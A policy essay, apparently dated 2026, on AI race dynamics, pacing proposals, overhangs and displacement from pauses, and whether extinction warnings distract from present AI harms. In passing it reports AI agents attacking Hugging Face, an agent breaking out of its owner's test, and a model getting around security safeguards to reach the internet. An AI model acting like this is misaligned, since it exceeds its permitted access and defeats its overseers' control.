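A later review, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022), describes a way to avoid needless regulation. Penalising all unsafe behaviour reduced it in the dilemma zone but also held back useful innovation when the risk was low. Penalising only developers who broke a voluntary safety promise greatly reduced unsafe behaviour without holding back that innovation. This gives some support to laws that enforce companies' existing safety promises.

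For AI safety, the model's most serious limitation is that it includes only the competitors' gains and losses. An extension spreads the harm from a setback among the developers, but still leaves out harm to anyone outside the race. A 20% chance of disaster can therefore be acceptable in the model. If the disaster could kill people who never entered the race, regulation would be worthwhile at far lower levels of risk.

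Han and colleagues note that talk about the race and how close AGI is might strongly influence what happens, but leave this for future work. Neither model tests whether warnings cause races, but the models do show how a race could become more dangerous if a warning brought in competitors, increased hostility or made the prize look closer.

### Race talk as an argument against regulation

Politicians and companies have often talked about an AI race without prompting from people worried about AI. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that the country leading in AI would rule the world. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) reported that more than a dozen governments had announced national AI plans by April 2019, and warned that the idea of an arms race was creating new risks. Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead,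 at a hearing that followed a scandal about Facebook users' data and was unrelated to superintelligence.

Companies have since used the same argument against safety laws. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful models. The website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, though he gave other reasons.

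In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) calls this way of thinking the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up safety rules in the hope that winning the race will make it more secure. He argues that this makes sense only if speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow companies down considerably, and the extra speed makes the country safer overall. He thinks all three assumptions are false.

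His case against a lasting lead is fairly strong. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Lawfare adds that AI products have few of the network effects that help early leaders stay dominant in other markets. More recent estimates still put the American lead at months, not years.

Abiri also argues that good regulation often helps innovation, but much of the research he draws on concerns environmental rules. His argument may apply to testing or reporting requirements, but it does not support pacing, which is meant to slow companies down. Supporters of pacing have to argue that the added safety is worth more than the lost speed.

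In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues made the fullest recent case against racing. They describe three dangers of a race between the United States and China. The United States might lose. The race might cause a war, because governments cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so each country could believe it would win. Both countries might also neglect safety and lose control of AI altogether. They think that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, and that American talk of a race could provoke it to start.

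The usual reply is that China would race no matter what the United States did. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that people often accept this reply without examining it, and that an arms race can leave both sides worse off even if one wins. There is still some reason to take the reply seriously, because leading Chinese developers have said openly that they want to build AGI. A government could also keep a race to superintelligence secret, so the absence of public signs does not prove that there is no race.

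Others question whether speed is so dangerous. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), which presents both sides of the debate, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the long, ambiguous period before AGI could be the most dangerous, because governments would be guessing about each other's progress. Faster development might shorten that period. Her argument is strongest if a clear result arrives before a serious accident. In a close race of the kind Armstrong and colleagues describe, clearer information about who is ahead would encourage more shortcuts.

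Some AI safety advocates have encouraged talk of an AI race, though it has other sources and their silence would not end it. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner warned about losing control of superintelligence and said the free world's survival depended on beating China. He then launched an investment fund, which by May 2026 reportedly managed more than $1.5 billion, largely in energy companies, chips and data centres. The publication Transformer traces the 2022 chip controls partly to officials whose backgrounds included research on existential risk. Transformer's main funder also supported some of the think tanks it criticises.

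### When warnings lead to restraint

Altman's own behaviour shows that a warning can also push towards a slowdown. Nine years after describing a Chinese AGI project to intelligence officials, he told reporters he had talked to the White House about the need to slow AI development. Axios reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording of the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, which employees of rival companies signed. Altman called the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

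The statement followed several disclosures about what AI systems had done. In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June, the company said that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code, and called for a way to pause development worldwide. In July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Companies with strong commercial reasons to compete then supported preparations for a joint slowdown, which is good evidence that warnings do not always cause racing. It is weaker evidence of restraint, because the signatories asked for tools but did not promise to slow down by any particular amount.

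In September, Altman and Elon Musk both agreed with Amodei's call for pacing. China rejected what it saw as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), and Thorbecke reports that Beijing regarded the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese models were advanced enough to face the type of risk Americans were discussing, and said their developers "may need to speed up their pace". This is the closest thing to a direct example of a warning encouraging a rival to go faster, but it was one executive's remark, and Huawei already had strong reasons to want faster progress.

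The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the warnings from Anthropic's researchers drew attention in China, where policymakers were already preparing for some of the same risks. The Chinese government had also warned in a safety framework that AI development might start to accelerate itself.

In November, days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals at odds with human expectations, and that this might threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan considered this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

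The essay shows that people close to power in China can describe AI as a danger to everyone as well as a prize. But it did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's view rather than a change in policy. Meanwhile, Chinese companies talk openly about recursive self-improvement. Zhipu, for example, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The timing does not show whether American warnings influenced the essay, because Chinese research or reports of the summer's accidents could have led to the same conclusion.

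### Which warnings are most likely to start a race

A warning's effect on a race seems to depend most on whether it describes a shared danger or a national advantage. Einstein's letter, Altman's pitch to intelligence officials and Aschenbrenner's essay all said or implied that a particular rival might get there first, and all recommended going faster. "Pacing the Frontier" named no enemy and asked for international tools. This pattern partly reflects what the writers already wanted, since people who favour a race will naturally mention a rival. Still, a reader who accepts that uncontrolled AI would harm every country will see less to gain from winning.

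A warning that mixes the two messages may lose the advantage of the peaceful one. When an American executive asks for both a slowdown and tighter limits on China's chips, Chinese officials can easily conclude that the safety argument is a cover for the chip argument, even if the executive sincerely believes both. Those officials would find it harder to dismiss scientists without a stake in an American company, or Chinese researchers speaking to their own government.

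Evidence of what AI can do is usually more persuasive than predictions, but it can either discourage a race or encourage one. An AI agent that breaks out of its owner's test is evidence of lost control, which makes the technology less attractive even to someone who wants to win. A model that can break into almost any computer, such as Mythos, looks like a weapon. Axios reports that Mythos pushed the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as gatekeeper for the industry, though it could have set off a race for better cyberweapons. Evidence that a model is powerful can lead to regulation when the government fears that its own companies will release something dangerous, but military agencies may still want the same model.

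A prediction about superintelligence is more dangerous in this respect, because nobody can inspect the accident it describes. Readers can believe that superintelligence would be enormously powerful but assume that their own engineers will keep it under control. Predictions are still sometimes necessary, because governments that waited for direct evidence of a catastrophe that kills everyone would act too late.

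None of this rests on strong evidence. There are only a few important cases, many things changed at once in each of them, and nobody knows what would have happened without the warning. Companies and politicians have publicly cited the race as a reason not to regulate, so that effect is well documented. It is also well documented that concern about AI risk influenced the founders of the leading companies, but how much this changed the speed of AI development is a guess. The claim that a shared danger produces restraint depends heavily on the events of 2026, and most of that restraint so far consists of statements.

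Researchers could test part of the question by showing officials in several countries different versions of the same warning, one about a rival's lead and one about an accident that harmed an AI system's own developer. They could then ask the officials how much they would spend on faster development or on an agreement. Officials might answer differently in a real crisis, but their answers would be better evidence than the anecdotes available now.

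People who give warnings can reduce the risk of fuelling a race by publishing how an accident happened and how to prevent it, with less emphasis on how powerful the model was. Rendall and colleagues recall that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Likewise, they want countries to share AI alignment methods, because no government gains when a rival loses control. Some of those methods would also make a rival's models more useful, so developers would have to decide case by case which ones to share.

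## When a restriction moves AI development instead of reducing it

Developers can comply fully with a restriction on AI and still make it almost useless, by doing the restricted work at another time, in another country or in a form the rule does not cover. This is displacement. Almost every rule causes some, and a restriction still achieves a net reduction if

activity prevented > extra activity beforehand + catching up afterwards + activity moved elsewhere + activity moved into other forms.

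Each term has to reflect how dangerous the activity is. If a rule stops a risky training run and the developer replaces it with a project half as risky, half the benefit remains.

### Hurrying before a rule starts

In 2008, the German economist Hans-Werner Sinn argued that climate policy could raise emissions in the short run, an effect he called the green paradox. Owners of oil and coal who expect policy to get steadily stricter expect their reserves to lose value, so they extract and sell more now. The extra supply makes fuel cheaper, and people burn more.

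Landowners in North Carolina reacted similarly to a law that limits logging where the endangered red-cockaded woodpecker lives. In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael (2003) studied logging on more than 1,000 forest plots from 1984 to 1990. The closer a plot was to woodpeckers, the more likely its owner was to fell the trees, and the younger the trees were when felled. The birds need old pines, so owners were apparently cutting early to keep the birds, and the logging limits, off their land.

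Suppose buyers purchase 100 AI chips a month and learn that a cap of 60 a month will start in six months. If they buy 140 a month until then and 60 a month afterwards, after a year they will have bought 1,200 chips, the same number as without the cap.

Announcing the cap even lets smaller projects start sooner. One that needs 700 chips can start after five months instead of seven. But the 240 extra chips make up for only six months of the cap, so a project that needs 1,500 chips has to wait 17 months instead of 15, and the shortfall keeps growing after that. The cap is therefore harmful if dangerous AI needs 700 chips and useful if it needs 1,500. Shorter notice improves the outcome in both cases. With one month's notice, buyers would end the year with 800 chips, and with no notice they would have 720.

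Chinese companies hurried to buy chips in 2023 because they feared new American controls. In August, the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 of Nvidia's A800 chips, worth $1 billion, for delivery that year, and a further $4 billion of chips for 2024. The controls arrived that October and covered the A800, so Nvidia could no longer deliver the 2024 orders without a licence.

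In the first three months of 2025, Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of the H20, another chip that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market, according to The Information. In April the US government immediately required Nvidia to have a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion in that quarter before the change, and another $2.5 billion of chips that it could not ship. Some of these orders would have come anyway, because demand for AI in China jumped after DeepSeek released a popular model in January. Nobody knows how many chips were extra. But in both cases the government interrupted the rush before Nvidia could fill the orders.

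Supply also limits how far buyers can rush to stockpile. If chip factories are already working at full capacity, one country's stockpile mostly comes out of another country's purchases rather than adding to the world's supply. Stored chips lose value as faster ones replace them. The green paradox has been weaker in practice than Sinn's argument might suggest. Corrado Di Maria, Ian Lange and Edwin van der Werf tested it on a 1990 American law that required power stations to cut sulphur pollution from 1995. Coal became cheaper after the announcement, and power stations may have burned somewhat more of it, but they did not switch to dirtier coal.

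A mild rule gives developers little reason to hurry. The European Union's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and models already on the market had two more years to comply. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after that date, so the model did not qualify for the extra time. A ban on training models above a certain level would give developers a much stronger reason to finish a training run early.

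### What builds up during a pause

A pause can also move AI development to a later date. Chips or methods that go unused during the pause create an overhang, which allows a sudden jump when the pause ends. The size of the overhang depends heavily on whether chip production also stops.

Suppose developers own 1,000 chips, factories make 100 more each month, and governments halt frontier training for a year. If the factories keep working, developers will have 2,200 chips when the halt ends, and the first training run afterwards can be more than twice as large as any before it. If the factories stop too, developers will have at most 1,000 chips, since some will have failed. An overhang can build up even while the chips are in use, because a company could use them to serve customers during the halt and move them back to research on the day it ends.

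Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company forbidden to train larger models still has a reason to look for better training methods. The company could use those methods all at once when the limit ends, or they could leak or be stolen earlier and speed up someone else. They think nearly every proposal for slowing AI creates some kind of overhang, whether in methods, computing power or finished models that a company may not yet use.

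A pause in nuclear weapons testing produced a large overhang of untested designs. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958, but their laboratories kept designing weapons. When the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, it carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. More nuclear tests took place in 1962 than in any other year. Worsening relations between the two sides over Berlin also contributed to the rush.

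Larsen and colleagues consider a pause that creates an overhang harmful on balance only if the faster progress later does more damage than the extra time does good. If developers catch up completely in the six months after a 12-month pause, they fit 18 months of progress into six, which is three times the normal speed. Anyone building a treaty or an inspection agency has gained a year. Alignment researchers who need to study each generation of models before the next one appears may be worse off, because the generations now arrive faster. Governments can avoid this sudden speedup by lifting limits slowly, as in Plan A, or by never lifting some of them.

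### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic delayed one pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, while its other research continued. Amodei said the delay would give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. He called six weeks "very substantial" for an industry in which leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

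Smaller experiments continued, and Amodei disclosed in a footnote that they would let Anthropic make up "some (but far from all) of the delay" (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). But if Lifland's median estimate is right, dangerous capabilities would arrive only two or three days late, and Anthropic would make up about 94% of the 42-day delay.

The two statements may be compatible. Amodei was probably thinking of Anthropic's next model, which could easily arrive several weeks late. Lifland's figure is for dangerous AI, which may be several models away. Improved methods could bring later models back almost to their original schedule. Even if the true figure were a week, Anthropic would recover more than 80% of the lost time.

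Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that helps to explain why one large training run matters so little. Software progress comes from trying out ideas, which takes both research labour, human or AI, and computing power to run experiments. In the formula, which comes from Ryan Greenblatt, the speed of progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45.

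Delaying a pretraining run takes away neither of these, and it might free some computing power for experiments. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would now use its chips for post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into a useful assistant or agent. In that case the pause would be part of the company's normal cycle. Another commenter replied that somebody would probably expose such a trick after such a public announcement. Nobody outside Anthropic has published evidence either way, though its embedded evaluators may be able to find out.

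By the same formula, a less noticed part of the announcement, the transfer of staff out of capabilities work, could cause a longer delay. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. If these people had supplied a tenth of the company's research labour, progress would slow by nearly 6%, or about three weeks over a year. The tenth is a guess, and the company could replace them with new staff or more AI agents. But unlike a delayed run, which only changes a date, a lasting transfer reduces the labour that capabilities work needs every day.

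### Why a 14-day wait can cost more time than a six-week delay

A waiting period between finishing a model and using it for AI research applies to every new model, so its effects add up. The table compares Lifland's estimates for Anthropic's 14-day wait with those for the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Both sets of estimates assume that the rule stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress.

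| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock ran the AI Futures Project's model themselves. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. They say the delays are limited because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

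A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose a new model would make research s times as fast as the model before it. In a wait of L days, researchers do L days of work with the old model, which would have taken them L/s days with the new one. Each wait therefore costs

L(1 − 1/s) days.

If each new model makes research one and a half times as fast, a 60-day wait delays progress by 20 days, or 120 days over six generations of models. A 14-day wait would add up to 28 days. These results are close to the published ones, but that is partly luck, since the figures for s and the number of generations are invented. If a new model speeds up research by only 10%, a 60-day wait causes a delay of less than six days. If it triples the speed, the delay is 40 days. Waiting periods therefore have the most effect once AI does much of the research, which is also when Amodei most wants a speed limit.

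In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) made a simpler estimate. He multiplied 14 days by six generations to get 84 days, and found the offer pitifully small. He assumed that no progress would happen during each wait and that no overhang would build up. Gould and Bostock's 37 days is less than half of his 84.

All these figures depend on generous assumptions about the rule. Lifland's estimate for 60 to 90 days counts every incremental improvement, but Amodei's version would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could introduce many small upgrades and never have to wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes to prevent this by comparing each new version with the last model that completed its wait, not with the version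 just before it, so small upgrades would eventually add up to a model that has to wait. It would also let training continue during the wait, partly because unused methods would build up if training stopped.

Lifland says the estimates are highly uncertain medians from wide distributions, so the real delay could be much shorter or longer. Gould and Bostock's agreement does not reduce that uncertainty much, because they used the same model. The ranking is probably more reliable than the number of days. A rule that repeatedly slows research should delay dangerous AI more than one postponed training run, whatever the exact speed of progress.

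A stronger limit would act on research directly. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest capping the share of a company's computing power that goes to capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the explosive phase of AI progress by a year. In their example, a company starts with 64% of its computing power in that research. Under the formula Tadepalli uses, cutting this to 15% would nearly halve the speed of software progress if labour stayed the same. The company could reverse the cut overnight if the cap ended, so this policy creates an overhang too.

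### Moving the work abroad

After the United States restricted chip sales to China, some Chinese companies moved work to countries where they could use the chips. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips there, and the engineers used the data on the drives to build an AI model. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access was a response to such arrangements. It applies according to who uses the chips, so moving work to another country is less useful as a way around the restriction.

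The same principle would apply to a law that slowed American developers. If it covered only data centres in the United States, a company could train its next model in the Gulf. If it covered American companies wherever they trained, a company would have to move its headquarters or sell its technology to avoid the law, which is much harder to do quietly. But staff could still leave for foreign companies, and foreign rivals could do the work themselves.

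Rivals can take over the work that a restricted developer gives up only if they have spare computing capacity. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, that the main American advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI. If that is right, Chinese companies could take over only a small part of the training that American companies gave up, unless the unused chips also moved abroad. Chinese developers would also have weaker American models to copy. People who fear that a failed moratorium would mainly benefit careless developers are worried about this kind of displacement. The problem is more serious among American companies, which all have plenty of chips, than between the two countries.

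Climate policy offers a rough comparison. When some countries put a price on carbon, factories elsewhere may produce more and cancel part of the reduction in emissions. In a 2012 comparison of economic models, this leakage ranged from 5 to 19% of the emissions saved, with an average of 12%. It can be much higher in a few industries, such as steel and cement. Software is easier to move than a steelworks, but the data centres needed for frontier training are no easier to move, and they are hard to hide.

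### Moving to work the rule does not cover

Any limit needs a definition, and developers can put their effort into whatever falls outside it. The naval treaty of 1922 limited battleships, so the naval powers competed by building large cruisers, many of them at the treaty's 10,000-ton limit. A second treaty in 1930 limited the number of cruisers. Even before then, the first treaty had probably reduced the arms race, because cruisers cost far less than battleships and were less powerful.

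Pachocki's proposal for common limits on pretraining has a similar gap, because companies could continue post-training. He suggests that developers agree not to go below a certain perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, until people can better understand and monitor AI. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human, which could then help build even more capable systems.

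A company could also deliberately train a model to score badly. Larsen and colleagues give the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to words containing that letter. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might struggle to decide whether a new training objective was a legitimate change or a way around the limit. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because a shared standard would slow development somewhat and companies could add further limits later.

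Restrictions that cover several kinds of work at once leave fewer gaps. Leaving politics aside, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) favors combining a cap on computing power for capabilities research with a rule that only older models may assist that research. The cap would slow development immediately, and the rule would have more effect later. Neither would work if a company could do the forbidden research on unmonitored chips. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) therefore recommends that companies regularly report what they use their computing power for, with outside auditors checking the reports, before or alongside almost any other limit.

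A safety requirement can also move computing power within a company without delaying dangerous capabilities. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, dangerous capabilities arrive later if the extra power for safety comes from capabilities research, but their arrival date doesn't change if it comes from customers.

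In Gan's model, however, moving computing power from customers to safety work early on still greatly reduces the chance of a catastrophe, from 75% to 51% in one case and from 25% to 14% in another. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. These results assume that more computing power reliably produces useful safety knowledge. If alignment researchers mainly need time to think, or access to later models, customers would lose services for much less benefit.

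### What a short delay can still achieve

Governments can limit displacement by announcing and applying a rule at the same time. An agency that already has the legal power can do this, as the Commerce Department did with Nvidia's H20 chip. A legislature usually can't, because months of public debate give companies notice. It could instead apply a chip limit to everything a company has bought since the day the bill was introduced, or limit the total number of chips a company may own. Chips bought during the debate would then count toward the limit, which would remove most of the reason to rush.

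A delay can also give a company time to improve its security. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to secure its systems, the next model will be harder to steal from the start of training, even if the delay barely changes when AI reaches dangerous milestones. Amodei says the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The count alone is weak evidence of better security, since some flaws matter far more than others, but an outside test of the defences in January would show whether they had improved.

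The delay's value as a signal depends on how much Anthropic gives up, and is harder to judge. If Lifland is right that Anthropic will recover nearly all of the six weeks, it gave up little, although it could not have been sure of that beforehand. It is also unclear whether the delay influenced rivals. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that, on the day of Amodei's announcement, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. But OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security safeguards to reach the internet, so it did not need Anthropic's example.

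Lifland sees more value in the 14-day wait as practice. Before a law can require a longer wait, somebody has to decide which models count as advancing the frontier, stop researchers from using a better tool that already exists, and check that they comply. Anthropic can learn to do this while a mistake means losing only two weeks. Lifland and colleagues have suggested that companies might eventually have to do their research with models at least nine months old, which would put far more pressure on staff to find exceptions. Anthropic's evaluators could make the experiment useful to legislators by publishing how often researchers asked for exceptions, how many they got, and what work they did while they waited.

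## Whether one AI risk takes attention from another

Since 2023, critics have said that warnings about human extinction from AI draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. *Nature*'s editors made this complaint in the same editorial in which they said such warnings encourage an AI race. In *Scientific American*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender wrote that AI companies' research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

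These critics could be right even if superintelligence is possible. Biased software already turns down job applicants, and criminals already use AI for fraud. The victims usually have little say in what governments discuss, far less than AI executives and famous scientists. If these executives and scientists steer officials towards a future danger, the companies can look responsible while avoiding rules that would cost them money now. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds that the people who put extinction first mostly belong to the wealthy global North, while countries such as Kenya have already suffered from misinformation campaigns.

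Warnings about extinction distract from AI's present harms only if those harms get less attention than they would have otherwise, and a shrinking share of the coverage doesn't prove that. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a month about AI, 90 of them about present harms. After a wave of warnings they print 200, of which 60%, or 120, are about present harms. If the total would otherwise have stayed at 100, with the same share about present harms, the warnings added 30 such articles. But if ChatGPT's success would have raised the total to 150 anyway, with 90% still about present harms, there would have been 135 such articles, so the warnings reduced the number by 15. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) similarly argues that talk of extinction need not have caused the boom in AI investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success brought in the investment,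 and faster development then made more people worry about extinction.

People who call the warnings a distraction may mean that they make the public care less about present harms, leave lawmakers less time for those harms, or draw money and experts away from them. Each claim needs its own evidence, because people can worry about two dangers at once even though researchers have to divide their time between them.

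### Public concern

The most direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Most participants read five news headlines with short introductions, either all about existential risks, all about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or all about the benefits of AI. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

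Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, so a few results would probably look significant by chance. The last column shows whether each result remains significant after a correction for this.

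| What participants rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Their likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Their impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

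Six of the seven changes are increases, although most are too small to distinguish from zero. The exception is the fall in perceived impact in May, which critics would predict, but it did not recur in the larger June experiment. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which would hardly matter even if it were real.

The experiments have limits. Participants read five headlines once, which is very different from hearing the same warning for years. They could also give every harm a high rating, so nobody had to choose between them. Oddly, they rated the impact of an existential catastrophe about as highly as that of immediate harms. Some may have used the scale to express a general unease about AI, in which case their ratings would not show a change in their priorities.

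Climate researchers have studied for much longer whether people worry less about one threat when another grows. They call this idea the "finite pool of worry", and some found support for it after the 2008 recession, when more people doubted that climate change was serious. The COVID-19 pandemic was a harder test. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. The survey had four measures of how serious people thought climate change was. Three did not change significantly, and the fourth fell by only 0.1 points out of 5. Asked about the future of the world, 55% considered climate change the bigger threat and 33% chose COVID-19.

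People did talk about climate change much less once the pandemic began. The word "climate" appeared in 0.145% of British tweets with a known location beforehand and in 0.064% during the first six months. The fall was even larger on Facebook in the United States, where *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) found that the typical daily share of links about climate change dropped from 0.25% to 0.05% in spring 2020, and the number of such links fell too. The share recovered briefly that autumn during record wildfires. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) also found, in data from the United States, Italy and China, that as attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not.

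Some evidence does suggest that one worry can displace another. Tweets about climate change became less fearful and angry as COVID-19 cases rose, though *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, describes the evidence that people have a limited capacity for worry as mixed. But a pandemic that closed schools and workplaces should have reduced other worries far more than a newspaper article about superintelligence does. Warnings about extinction probably don't make the public noticeably less concerned about present harms, though they may well change what people talk about.

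### Lawmakers' time

That difference between worry and attention matters more in a parliament. A legislator may care equally about bias, fraud and extinction, but a committee has only so many days for hearings. Spisak and colleagues cite a 1992 theory by the communication researcher Jian-Hua Zhu that public issues compete for a fixed amount of attention, so one can gain attention only if others lose it.

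Catastrophic risks have sometimes taken most of the attention. At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, three of the four discussions about risks were about catastrophic ones. The fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The British organisers said other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with everyday harms. That is a reasonable way to divide the work if those bodies then do it. That same week, Biden's executive order on AI covered dangerous models as well as bias, fraud, privacy and job losses.

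American states have passed far more laws about everyday harms than about catastrophes. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July, plus 28 on data centres. Fourteen of them regulated companion chatbots, which are designed to act as friends or partners, and at least six restricted how health insurers use AI. Only Illinois was close to enacting a full frontier safety law. Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protections from such laws. The year before, 20 of the 210 bills in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) had become law or passed a legislature. The most common subjects were health care, chatbots and measures to protect innovation.

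Efforts to regulate one present harm have clearly weakened. Brennen describes a near-total collapse of broad laws against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment by software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Colorado passed such a law in 2024 and greatly weakened it in 2026. But frontier safety laws can hardly be the whole explanation, because states passed so few of them. Brennen thinks federal pressure probably influenced which subjects states chose. The order Trump signed in December 2025 threatened many state AI laws but said the federal government should leave laws on child safety and data centres alone, and states then passed many of both kinds.

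In some discussions, AI risks of any kind compete for attention with AI's expected benefits. *Regulating AI* (2026) found that 30 of the US states it examined (83%) discussed how AI could help government services, while 21 (58%) discussed its risks. Critics who object to the attention given to extinction risk may therefore be focusing too narrowly. Someone who wants more discussion of AI discrimination might gain more from shortening the discussion of public-service chatbots than from ending the discussion of extinction.

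Counting laws is a crude way to measure attention. Governors, lobbyists and newspapers can spend more time on one frontier bill, as they did on SB 1047 in California, than on a dozen narrow bills about insurance. Hearings show how varied the subjects are, but not how much attention each one took from the others. Congressional committees held four hearings on AI in one week of September 2025, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025), and in November a House subcommittee held another about chatbots and mental health, as LaCasse reported. Researchers could learn more by comparing the hours committees spend on each subject before and after a prominent warning.

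Some people make the opposite complaint, that everyday harms draw attention away from catastrophic ones. The LessWrong post *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues* lists replies to the critics, including that governments already have laws for current harms but few for threats of extinction. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal study, found that neither the EU's AI Act nor the AI laws American states had passed by then directly addressed extinction. California and New York have since passed laws on catastrophic risks, so the gap has narrowed.

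The state figures seem to support this complaint better than the critics' one, since states passed 14 laws on companion chatbots alone in six months. But legislators acted on chatbots largely because of court cases in which families said a chatbot had encouraged a child's suicide. Without those cases, they might have spent the time on roads or schools rather than on another AI risk. Both complaints lack evidence of what lawmakers would otherwise have done. It is plausible that catastrophic risks took up officials' time at international summits, but there is little sign that they did so in American state legislatures.

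### Money, staff and official priorities

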